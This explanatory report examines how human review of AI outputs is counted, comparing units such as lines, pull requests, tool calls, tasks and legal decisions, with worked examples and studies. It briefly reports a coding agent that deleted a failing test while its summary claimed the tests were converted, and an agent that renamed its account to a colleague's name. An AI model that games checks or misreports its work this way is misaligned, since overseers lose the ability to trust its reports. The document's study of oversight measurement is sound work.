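# Units and denominators for counting human review of AI outputs

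## What a review coverage figure is made of

Review coverage is the share of an AI system's work that a person has inspected. Few companies use the term, but many make claims about it, especially for software. In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it, according to *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026).

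Google's 75% is the share of new code that AI wrote, not the share that engineers reviewed. The statement that engineers approved the code gives no separate figure, but taken literally it means they approved all of the AI-written code, which would be 100% coverage. To rely on that, a reader would need to know whether Google counted lines, characters or whole changes, and whether "new code" includes tests, configuration files and experiments that never reached a product. The reader would also need to know which record the count came from, which months it covered, and what an engineer had to do before a piece of code counted as approved.

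The public wording about approval has changed. In October 2024, when AI wrote a little over a quarter of Google's new code, Pichai told investors that the code was then "reviewed and accepted by engineers", as quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse #113*. By 2026 the wording was "approved". The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* described this approval as review by human developers, while Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) gave the 75% figure without mentioning approval. Saying that code was approved is different from saying it was reviewed, because an engineer can approve a change without reading it.

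Other statements have a clear unit but contain no measurement. Boris Cherny, who leads work on Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, told NPR in an interview carried by WYSU (2025), "Every line of code should be reviewed by an engineer." The unit is the line, but "should" makes this a rule, which doesn't show how many lines an engineer did review.

### The fraction and its five choices

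Written out, the figure is a simple fraction:

review coverage = number of units inspected ÷ number of units in the population

A review coverage figure depends on five choices: the unit, the population, the frame, the test for "inspected" and the time window. To illustrate these, suppose a housing association uses an AI program to draft letters to tenants. In March the program drafted 200 letters, clerks looked at 180 of them before they went out, and the manager reported review coverage of 90%.

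**The unit** is the item being counted. The manager counted letters, and the clerks covered 180 of the 200, or 90%. Suppose the 200 letters contained 1,000 paragraphs in total, and the 20 that nobody looked at had 15 paragraphs each. Counted in paragraphs, the same review covered 700 out of 1,000, or 70%.

**The population** is all the units the figure is meant to describe, and the denominator is the number of those units. If the manager's claim is about letters, the denominator is 200. But the program also answered 100 e-mails in March and sent the replies without any clerk seeing them. If the manager tells the board "we review what the AI writes to tenants", her claim covers 300 messages, and her coverage is 60%.

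**The frame** is the list or log that someone counts from. The manager took her 200 from the program's log, but a clerk at the front desk had drafted 40 more letters with a separate chatbot, and no log recorded them. The population of AI-drafted letters was 240, and the frame held 200 of them. If nobody checked the missing 40, true coverage was 180 out of 240, or 75%. If somebody checked them all, it was 220 out of 240, or about 92%. The manager cannot tell which, and nothing in her log indicates that the other 40 exist. The claim determines the population, but the frame depends on what the office happened to record, so the two can differ for years without anyone noticing.

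**The test for "inspected"** is what must happen to a unit before it counts in the numerator. In this office, a letter counted once a clerk had opened it and pressed "send". If the manager had asked, she might have learned that the clerks read 120 letters to the end, which would give 60% coverage, and compared 30 with the tenant's file, which would give 15%.

The test also has to specify who does the inspecting, because in software the reviewer may be another AI. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* describes an automated reviewer, built on Anthropic's model Claude, that Anthropic runs on all proposed changes to its code. Every change there gets a review, but that doesn't show how many are reviewed by a person. Kerner's *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (2026) reports a survey by the trade publication LeadDev of 377 engineers and engineering leaders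 in the United States and Europe, in which 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those same agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review and so had an interest in the subject, sponsored the survey. Only 14% of respondents said their organisations had clearly defined and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. At most of the others, two teams asked for their coverage would probably apply different tests.

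**The time window** is the period that the count covers. All 20 unchecked letters went out in the last week of March, when two clerks were ill. Coverage was 150 out of 150 for the first three weeks and 30 out of 50 for the last. The monthly figure of 90% is correct, but no single week had 90% coverage. The window also needs a closing date for inspections. If the clerks inspected the 20 letters in April and the manager counted them, coverage for March would rise to 100%, even though the tenants had already had those letters for some time.

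### Agents, actions, tasks, traces and pull requests

A letter is easy to count because it arrives whole and a clerk can read it from top to bottom. Agents do a growing share of AI work, and their actions are harder to divide into units.

An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps, whereas the simplest kind of chatbot just answers and waits. Anthropic describes an agent as running in a loop in which it plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats. Suppose the housing association asks an agent to handle a tenant's complaint about a broken boiler. The agent opens the tenant's file, searches the repair records, books a heating engineer, drafts a letter and sends it. Each of these is an action, meaning a step in which the agent uses a tool, and software usually logs it as a "tool call". The task is everything between receiving the goal and handing back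 a result. Here one task contains five actions, and a clerk who reads the letter has looked at the product of one of them.

The trace is the recorded sequence of the agent's actions, its tools' results, and any reasoning it wrote down. It can differ from the agent's own account of the work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a session in which a coding agent had to update a set of software tests. The agent's closing summary listed the tests as converted, with a green tick, but the trace shows that it had deleted one failing test.

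Programmers have their own unit, the pull request, which is a set of proposed changes to a program submitted for review. A colleague looks at the changes, comments, and approves or refuses them. After approval, someone merges them into the shared code. Pull requests are easy to count because the software that hosts the code records each one and who approved it, but they range in size from a corrected comma to thousands of lines. Fortune (2026) quoted Cherny as saying he had shipped 22 pull requests on one day and 27 the day before, all written entirely by Claude. Those figures don't show how many lines the 49 pull requests contained, or how many of those lines a second person read.

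### Two published sets of figures

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closest to giving a large-scale coverage figure for agents. The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from customers who connect their own software to its models, and estimated that 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way.

The unit is the tool call, so an agent that edits files hundreds of times counts far more toward the 73% than one that finishes its job in two steps. Anthropic would have had trouble using a larger unit because it can't reliably link separate customer requests into whole sessions. The population is Anthropic's customer traffic and the frame is its own records, so the figure excludes agents built on other companies' models. The data run from late 2025 to early 2026, which is a long time ago for this technology.

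The test is the weakest part. Anthropic had Claude judge from the context of each tool call whether a person was involved. When staff checked a portion by hand, Claude was nearly always right where it had found no human, but it sometimes found one who was not there, for instance because the agent was processing a message a person had written earlier. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. The estimates could also be too low, since a customer's staff may review the work later, where Anthropic cannot observe them. The standard of "in the loop in some way" is also loose, because a person who started the agent and answered one question could meet it without having inspected the sampled action. The 73% is better read as a rough measure of how often people were present.

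The average also depends on which tool calls it includes. Anthropic put human involvement at 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and at 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. A company that reported only on simple tasks could publish the higher number without misstating anything.

Anthropic released a second set of figures in September 2026, about the agents that work inside the company. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, summarises them. Agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and an automatic monitor blocked about 0.002% of them before they took effect. A separate system examines work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which the 50 or so with the highest priority go to human reviewers. The 50 should not be compared with the billion, because a transcript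 can contain many decisions and the first figure covers a week while the second covers a month. People see about 0.05% of the flagged transcripts by this route. Employees who work alongside the agents presumably read some of the rest, but neither number includes that reading.

Coverage counts what a person inspected, and someone can inspect everything and still miss most of what matters. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), by the software vendor Unless, cites results that Anthropic had published for Claude Code, which can ask its user's permission before it acts. Users approved 97% of the requests, and human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while an automated check caught 89%. If every command had waited for a person's approval, coverage counted this way would have been 100%. This report deals only with the count, which is worth getting right even though it leaves out the quality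 of the review.

### Who uses the figures

Companies need coverage figures first of all to decide how many people to put on review and which work can go out unreviewed. AI tools have put considerable pressure on review. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In the LeadDev survey that Kerner reported, half of the respondents said pull requests per developer had risen by 25% or more since they adopted AI tools, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. A manager facing this can hire reviewers, slow the agents down or let some changes through unread. If she has no coverage figure, she may already be letting changes through unread without knowing it.

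Governments could use review coverage figures in regulation. As AI takes over more AI research, policymakers may have to decide what companies must report and whether the law should require a minimum of human involvement, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026). A legal minimum would need a defined unit, just as a company's own claim does. If a regulator required people to review 95% of AI outputs without defining an output, each company would choose its own definition.

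Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. One of the 14 measures they propose for tracking automation and its effects comes close to a coverage record. A company would take a random sample of AI-generated outputs, such as pull requests, analyses of experiments and logs of how a training run was monitored. For each output, it would record whether a person reviewed it, what kind of review that was, how much AI helped with the review, and what defects were found, when, and how serious they were. The company could then compare defect rates at different levels of review, which would link the amount of review to its quality.

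Chan and colleagues rate review coverage as the most laborious of their oversight measures. Many outputs mix human and machine work, so a company may first have to build a system that labels which parts are which. They also expect the figures to be hard to compare across companies, because one may count a quick glance as review while another counts only a detailed audit.

Outsiders mostly have to take the underlying choices on trust. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents its figures on agent oversight as a service to the public, third parties and governments, and includes a plan to give independent evaluators inside access to monitor such metrics. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came from an early case of roughly this kind of access. METR, a research group that evaluates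 AI systems, examined internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and was largely free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. That may be a fair reason, but the redactions leave the public with little means of checking the evidence behind METR's conclusions.

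## How the choice of unit changes the figure

An evaluator with full access to a company's records would still have to decide what to count. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected public records of coding agents that ran on the code-hosting site GitHub between May 2025 and September 2026. The same body of work can be counted as 363,624 tasks, 635,886 sessions (single runs of an agent), about 28.5 million tool calls or 317,878 pull requests. There are about 90 tool calls for every pull request. Someone who read every pull request could report full coverage without opening any log of how the agents had produced them.

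### Six possible units

Language models read and write in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. Tokens are all roughly the same size, and AI companies count them automatically because most charge by the token. But a single token has no consequence by itself, and reviewers don't work in tokens, so someone would have to estimate token coverage from what the reviewers read. The total also depends on whether it includes the tokens the model read as well as those it wrote. *CacheWise* (2026), a study of the computing load that coding agents create, found that their ratio of tokens read to tokens written was about 21 times that of chatbots. One user request sets off a long chain of model requests, and unless earlier processing is stored, the model has to process the earlier text again each time. A denominator of all tokens would therefore consist mostly of text the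 agent had read, some of it many times.

Lines are the traditional unit for code, and the software that stores a project's code counts how many each change adds and deletes. Lines are fairly even in size, and a reviewer does at least read them. But their consequences vary widely, since one line can delete a database while thousands of others sit in program-generated files that nobody is meant to read. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied review in 2,135 repositories (each holding one project's code and history) belonging to AI developers. They included generated files in their line counts but capped each pull request at 20,000 lines, which limits the influence of a few very large ones.

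A document can be a letter, a report, a file or, in software, a pull request. Documents are easy to count, and they often take effect as a whole, when someone sends, publishes or merges them. However, their average size can change over time. In the data that Bodkin and colleagues published, the average reviewed pull request with no detected AI use grew from about 350 lines in January 2024 to about 600 in June 2026, and the average one with AI use had about 770. A company with a steady review rate over that period would have been asking its reviewers to read far more code per review.

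Size also affects which pull requests end up in the population. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) reports a finding by Ehsani and colleagues that developers merge larger agent-written changes less often, so a count of merged pull requests leaves out a disproportionate number of the large ones. The choice of unit can also affect whether AI work looks larger or smaller than human work. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, found that commits involving AI changed fewer files and lines than human ones. A commit is a saved set of changes, and one pull request can contain many. Bodkin and colleagues found that pull requests with traces of AI use made up 16.8% of those submitted in the second quarter of 2026 but 22.5% of the lines, so they were larger on average than the others. The two studies also cover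 different periods and kinds of tool, which may explain part of the contrast.

A transaction is an entry in a system of record, such as a payment, a refund or an order. It resembles what many laws call a decision, although legal definitions vary. Transactions have consequences and are easy to count, but their amounts differ. Suppose an AI program issues 950 refunds of £20 and 50 of £1,000, and staff check only the large ones. They have then reviewed 5% of the refunds by number and 72% by value. Neither figure includes refunds the program refused, because a refusal leaves no payment in the accounts.

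Most agent software logs actions automatically, and Anthropic used the action as the unit for its sample of tool calls. But actions vary enormously in size. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents' workloads, found that 70% of Claude's tool calls took less than a second each and together took under 1% of the time spent on tools. Calls longer than a minute made up 4.9% of the total but took 92% of the time. Duration is also a poor guide to importance, because in some of the long calls the agent is waiting for a person to answer a question.

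Actions also change during a task, with agents typically inspecting files and data first and then moving towards running programs and writing changes (*Agentic AI Workload Characteristics*, 2026). A reviewer who read the first half of every trace could report 50% coverage by action but would have seen mostly harmless actions.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to the wrong person and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The run contained 98 actions, but only the renaming and the message changed anything outside the agent. A reviewer who read the other 96 would have covered 98% of the actions but missed the two that had outside effects.

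A whole task is the unit closest to what a manager or customer cares about, because it ends in a result that someone uses. It is also the hardest unit to define. Richards and colleagues treat a developer's assignment as the task and each later request as a new session within it, whereas other researchers use "session" for the entire conversation. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can lengthen a task from 20 operations to 80. Counting by task is most misleading when a person reads only the result and the company records the whole task as reviewed.

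### One hundred tasks and three coverage figures

Suppose an agent completes 100 tasks in a week. Ninety are small, with 10 actions and 2 pages of output each. The other ten are large, with 500 actions and 20 pages each. People review the small tasks in full and don't look at the large ones.

| Unit | In the 90 small tasks (reviewed) | In the 10 large tasks (not reviewed) | Total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
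| Task | 90 | 10 | 100 | 90% |
| Page | 180 | 200 | 380 | 47% |
| Action | 900 | 5,000 | 5,900 | 15% |

All three figures are correct. They differ because the large tasks make up a tenth of all tasks but contain just over half of the pages and 85% of the actions.

The size of the gap follows a general rule. Give each task a size s, such as its number of pages, and a value r, which is 1 if people reviewed the task and 0 if they did not. Coverage by task, or simple coverage, is the mean of r. Coverage by page is the number of reviewed pages divided by the number of all pages. Dividing both of those numbers by the number of tasks gives:

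size-weighted coverage = mean of (s × r) ÷ mean of s

Covariance is a measure of whether two quantities tend to rise together. For size and review it is:

covariance of s and r = mean of (s × r) − (mean of s × mean of r)

Dividing this second equation by the mean of s turns its right-hand side into size-weighted coverage minus simple coverage. So:

size-weighted coverage − simple coverage = covariance of s and r ÷ mean of s

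In the example, the average task has 3.8 pages. The mean of s × r is 180 reviewed pages divided by 100 tasks, or 1.8. The covariance is 1.8 − (3.8 × 0.9) = −1.62, and dividing by 3.8 gives about −0.43. Coverage therefore drops about 43 points, from 90% by task to 47% by page. The average task has 59 actions, and the mean of s × r is 9, so the covariance is 9 − (59 × 0.9) = −44.1. Dividing by 59 gives about −0.75, so coverage by action is about 15%.

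The two figures agree only when the covariance is zero, meaning review has no overall tendency to rise or fall with task size. This is always true if all tasks are the same size, or if people review all of them or none. Choosing tasks at random makes it true on average, but a single draw could still miss most of the large tasks. When review does tend to rise or fall with size, more uneven sizes widen the gap. People skipped the same ten tasks whether size is measured in pages or actions, but a large task has 10 times the pages of a small one and 50 times the actions, so the gap is wider for actions. In the refund example, staff checked the largest items, so the covariance was positive and coverage by value was far higher than coverage by number.

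The same arithmetic applies when researchers combine results from many projects. Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 accounts that submitted pull requests in bulk, each with at least 300 merged in a single quarter. In June 2026, 19.8% of the merged pull requests from these accounts had a human review. When the researchers instead averaged the review rates of the repositories, weighting each by its number of core contributors, they got 43.9%. The first figure is lower because the repositories that took in the most bulk pull requests per contributor tended to review a smaller share of them.

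The choice also changes the trend. In October 2025 the figures had been 42.6% and 50.9%, so over eight months review of these accounts fell by more than half or by seven points, depending on the unit. Both series cover accounts that qualified by volume alone, and Bodkin and colleagues did not check how much of their work AI had written.

### Rolling parts up into wholes

Reviewers often inspect only parts of what a company reports as a whole, so the company needs a rule for when the whole counts as reviewed. Suppose a task has 20 actions and a person reviews each independently with probability 0.9. Under an all-actions rule, the task counts as reviewed only if the person inspected every action, which has a probability of 0.9^20, or about 12%. Under an any-action rule, one inspected action is enough, and the task is practically certain to count. If the rule requires at least 18 of the 20 actions,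 the probability is about 68%. Under all three rules, the person reviews 90% of actions on average.

The all-actions rule becomes harder to meet as tasks get longer. At the same 0.9 probability, 35% of tasks with 10 actions would pass, but fewer than 1% of tasks with 46, about the average number of tool calls per session that Richards and colleagues found. For 90% of 20-action tasks to pass, reviewers would have to cover about 99.5% of actions. Under this rule, a company's coverage could fall just because its agents took on longer tasks.

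Real reviewers don't choose actions independently, and many probably read a whole trace or skip it. If they read 90% of traces in full and skip the rest, all three rules give 90%. If they miss two actions in every 20-action task, they still cover 90% of actions, but no task passes the all-actions rule and every task passes the any-action rule. A wide gap between the all-actions and any-action figures therefore suggests that reviewers read parts of many tasks but finish few.

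A company could also apply the all-actions rule only to actions that change something outside the agent. The run with the renamed account had two of these, and if each had a 0.9 probability of being seen, a person would have seen both 81% of the time. This seems the most sensible of the rules, because people would have to inspect the actions that can do harm but not every file search. However, someone would have to sort actions into those that change things and those that don't, and a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) can do either.

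### What studies of agent-written pull requests have found

Software researchers measured review coverage well before coding agents existed, usually as the number of changes someone reviewed divided by the number of changes made. *Code Smells Detection via Modern Code Review* (2022) describes a 2014 study by McIntosh and colleagues of three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK, which found that poorly reviewed code was associated with more defects after release. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) reports Bavota and Russo's finding that unreviewed changes were more than twice as likely to introduce bugs. Both results are correlations, so they don't show how much more review would reduce defects. The usual measure is an any-part rule, since one person's review is enough for a change to count, however long the change is.

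Several studies have measured human review of pull requests that agents wrote. Two of them use the dataset from *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), which contains 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents up to August 2025. The dataset has comments and reviews for only 33,596 of these, from projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub users star projects they like or want to follow). Findings about review from this dataset therefore rest on less than 4% of its pull requests, all from fairly popular projects.

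Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, analysed all 33,596 pull requests. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) used only closed pull requests from projects with at least 500 stars. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, used a different collection and followed 2,860 repositories until February 2026.

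| Study | Agent-written pull requests counted | Test for human review | Share that met the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues | 33,596, up to August 2025 | Recorded participation by a person | 15.9% |
| Duma and colleagues | The 9,616 in projects that also had human-written ones | Recorded participation by a person | 30.1% |
| *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* | 11,048 closed ones | Left after removing those that only bots reviewed | 88.7% |
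| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged in February 2026, all projects pooled | Any human review | About 88% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged over the whole period, average of projects | Any human review | 65.5% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged over the whole period, average of projects | Review by someone other than the person who ran the agent | 25.4% |
| Bodkin and colleagues | Merged in June 2026, with traces of AI use, excluding bulk accounts | Formal review by a person other than the author | 71.2% |

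Every row uses the pull request as its unit, yet the shares run from 16% to 89%. Some of the spread comes from the choice of projects. The rate Duma and colleagues found almost doubles when they look only at projects with both human and AI authors, and in those projects the rate for human-written pull requests was no higher, at 30.8%. The low overall figure thus seems to reflect which projects the agents worked in more than any reluctance to review AI-written code.

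The test for whether a pull request was reviewed matters at least as much. Duma and colleagues treated a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even though someone may have approved it silently. Their total of 39,122 comments equals the number of general discussion comments in the dataset. Li and colleagues list another 28,875 review verdicts and 19,450 comments on particular lines in separate tables, so the 15.9% may leave out a lot of recorded review.

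*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* has the opposite problem. It kept 9,799 pull requests as "human-reviewed", but Duma and colleagues found only 5,350 with any human participation in the larger set. The choice of projects can't explain the difference. The filter may have removed pull requests on which only bots had commented and kept those with no comments at all. Neither the 16% nor the 89% is reliable.

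Agarwal and colleagues' results depend on how they combined projects and months. In the pooled data, the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, slightly below the rate for human-written ones. The average across projects for the whole period was 34.5%, because it includes the early months and weights all projects equally. In the median project, the share was close to zero every month. Pooled figures can depend on a few projects. Of the 2,361 projects in *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026), only a relatively small group used agents intensively.

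Agarwal and colleagues also show that the comparison with human-written code can reverse depending on whether the agent counts as an author or a tool. In the average project, 40.1% of agent-written pull requests were reviewed only by the person who had set the agent to work. If the agent counts as the author, that person is an independent reviewer, and 65.5% of agent-written pull requests had independent review, compared with 48% of human-written ones. If the agent counts as a tool, that person is reviewing their own work, and the share of agent-written pull requests with independent review drops to 25.4%.

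None of these studies gives the share of agent-written lines that a person reviewed. Bodkin and colleagues come closest by counting reviewers' comments per thousand lines. The review rate for pull requests without detected AI use was 77% in January 2024 and 79% in June 2026. Over the same period, comments per thousand lines of reviewed code fell from about 4.1 to 1.8. The June 2026 figure for pull requests with AI use was 1.4. Reviewers may have had less to say because automated tools had already caught the simple errors, so the drop doesn't prove that they paid less attention. But it does show that the review rate for pull requests can stay steady while the number of comments per line changes greatly. The line totals cover only reviewed pull requests, so nobody can calculate the share of lines reviewed from them.

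Two other studies found similar results. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agent-written pull requests. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their effort on line-by-line comments fell by 22%. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests at a software company that had told its engineers to double their output with AI. Each reviewer's load roughly doubled, the additional pull requests were larger, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Automated review also overtook human review in coverage.

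### One standard unit or several

A single standard unit would make figures easier to compare. Companies already differ in what they count as review, and letting them choose the unit adds another difference. It also lets a company calculate coverage several ways and publish the highest figure, which in the 100-task example is 75 percentage points above the lowest. A legal minimum would also be simpler to set in one unit.

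No unit is good enough to use alone. Tokens and lines are fairly stable in size but are poor measures of consequences, while tasks and transactions have consequences but vary greatly in size. Bodkin and colleagues propose auditing "contributions", meaning pieces of research work that change an organisation's products or beliefs and for which a person or team is accountable. One contribution may contain hundreds of agent runs. This unit suits their aim of questioning the people responsible about what they have built, but it would make a poor denominator because someone has to judge where each contribution begins and ends. Companies measured by any single unit would also have a reason to bundle or split work to raise their score.

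Reporting review rates in several units is useful because the differences between them are informative. A reader who sees that 90% of tasks but 15% of actions were reviewed knows that the longest tasks went unreviewed, which neither figure would show alone. Reporting the extra figures often takes little work, since the software that logs tasks and pull requests usually logs tool calls and lines too. The main objection is that a press office would have more figures to choose from, and most readers will see only the one it chooses.

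A short, fixed list of figures would meet most of that objection. It should include coverage by action and coverage by task, with the rule for counting a task as reviewed stated beside the task figure. The most useful addition would be coverage of actions that change something outside the agent, once companies agree on how to identify them. For the 100 tasks above, a company could report that people reviewed every action in 90% of tasks, and that those tasks contained 15% of all actions.

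## What counts as one decision

Engineers count actions and tasks, but laws on automated systems most often use the decision as their unit. A decision affects a particular person. Someone who is refused a loan or loses a job can complain, ask for reasons or demand that a human review the decision. Those rights would make no sense for a token or a tool call.

Decisions become hard to count when several systems and people contribute to one result. Suppose one program scores job applicants, a second ranks them and a manager signs the list of people to interview. That could be one decision, three, or one per applicant. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. These labels help describe the chain but don't determine the count, because a recommendation that the manager always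 follows has the same effect as a decision.

### When a credit score is a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The regulation doesn't define "decision", but its preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without human intervention.

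In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted the word "decision" in *OQ v Land Hessen* (case C-634/21), which lawyers call SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman, OQ, a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions, which would mean that the lender had made one decision and SCHUFA none.

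The court disagreed. Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision is solely automated, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The court took these conditions in turn:

- **A decision.** Article 22 covers acts that significantly affect someone as well as acts with legal effects, and the preamble says a decision "may include a measure". The court concluded that the term was broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay a loan.
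- **Solely automated.** Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, and the German court's question had described the scoring as automated.
- **A significant effect.** The German court had found that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, too low a score led to refusal in almost all cases. A score with that much influence significantly affected the applicant.

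When a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. The court also reasoned that if scoring were only a preparatory step, the agency would not have to explain the logic behind the score, because it would have made no decision, and the lender could not explain it, because lenders generally don't have that information. Boardman concludes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency, not just the lender, must comply with Article 22.

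Under the ruling, coverage depends on whether someone counts the bank's decisions or the agency's. Suppose loan officers open every application and refuse nearly everyone with a low score. The bank could report that a person reviewed 100% of its refusals, while the agency would have to report that nobody reviewed any of its scores for the same applicants. The agency can't count its decisions from its own records, because a score is a decision if a bank follows it almost automatically but may be only information if another bank weighs it against other evidence. The court also set no threshold for "strongly". Its finding about "almost all cases" concerned low scores, which leaves open whether a high score that an officer then examines is also a decision.

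### The UK and New York tests

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive (Erskine-Fox, 2026, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Organisations may make such decisions more freely than before, but limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. If the decision is significant, they must inform the person and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention.

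Ministers can declare by regulation whether certain kinds of case have meaningful human involvement, so they could change a company's coverage figure even if its staff review the same number of decisions. The Act also has a looser test for the intelligence services, whose decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. If an analyst approved 500 recommendations without reading them, coverage would be 100% under that test, because the analyst could have rejected each one, but zero under the test of meaningful involvement.

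The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new rules in March 2026. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026; ADM means automated decision-making) requires human involvement every time an organisation makes a decision about a person, and before the decision takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. A company that checks 5% of its decisions can't count the other 95% as reviewed. In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected final guidance later in 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice.

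New York City's Local Law 144 (2021) covers any tool that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a score, classification or recommendation, if employers use it to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The law defines an employment decision as screening candidates for a job or employees for promotion. In *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) confirms that this includes screening at any point in the process.

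The two laws treat human involvement differently. If a recruiter reads every application alongside its score and weighs both, the UK's rules on automated decisions don't apply. New York's law can still apply, because the tool may have "substantially" assisted her, though an employer could dispute that. But New York's law requires no human review, so an employer can comply by having a yearly bias audit, publishing a summary of it and notifying candidates, even if its review coverage is zero. The summary must state how many applicants the audit covered, but that number may not work as the denominator for one employer's review coverage, because an audit may pool data from several employers.

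Enforcement of New York's law has also been weak. A December 2025 audit by the State Comptroller called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

### One thousand applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply for ten jobs. A system scores them and rejects the 900 lowest-scoring applicants before anyone sees their applications. A recruiter reads the other 100 and hires ten. The ICO's *Key findings* describes a larger, real process at a company that receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 roles.

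| What counts as one decision | Decisions | Reviewed by a person | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final choice about a shortlisted applicant | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Filtering of an applicant | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Each stage for each applicant | 1,100 | 100 | 9% |
| Rejection | 990 | 90 | 9% |

The employer can truthfully say that a person makes every final hiring decision. But if filtering each application counts as a decision, coverage is 10%. Even that slightly overstates human review, because the recruiter read the 100 applications after the filter had passed them. She could still reject those applicants, but nobody looked at the 900 who failed. Counting the filtering and the final choice as separate decisions adds 100 to the denominator and lowers coverage to 9%. The ICO comes close to this count when it describes human involvement in each decision, about each candidate and at each stage.

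The last row shows that a person read the applications of all ten people who got jobs, but of only 90 of the 990 who didn't.

Having a person sign off on each rejection wouldn't necessarily raise coverage. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who sees each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. She has been trained to review every score, but she concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked the button. If the recruiter in the example had confirmed all 900 rejections this way, coverage by applicant would still be 10%.

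The ICO's *Introduction* reports that the ICO contacted 37 employers during 2025. Most thought the rules on automated decisions were unlikely to apply to them, but the ICO concluded that 16 were probably making such decisions. It had picked employers that seemed likely to use automated tools, so the result can't be generalized to all employers.

### Counting the point that settles the outcome

One solution is to count a decision at the step that settles a person's outcome in practice. For the 900 applicants, that step was the filter, and for the other 100 it was the recruiter's choice. Each applicant then counts once, and human review covers 10% of decisions.

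The argument for this unit extends the reasoning in SCHUFA, although the court was interpreting a legal right, not designing a statistic. If a low score nearly always leads to rejection, the score effectively rejects the applicant, whatever the employer calls the later steps. An employer can't remove the 900 from the denominator by calling the filter a recommendation. It also can't raise its coverage by giving the shortlist three more interviews and counting each as another reviewed decision.

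This unit also sets a deadline for review. In another of the ICO's examples, a bank's system decides whether to offer customers higher credit limits, and a person reviews a case only if the customer challenges the result. The bank could usefully count those later reviews, but it should report them separately, since customers who never complain get no review.

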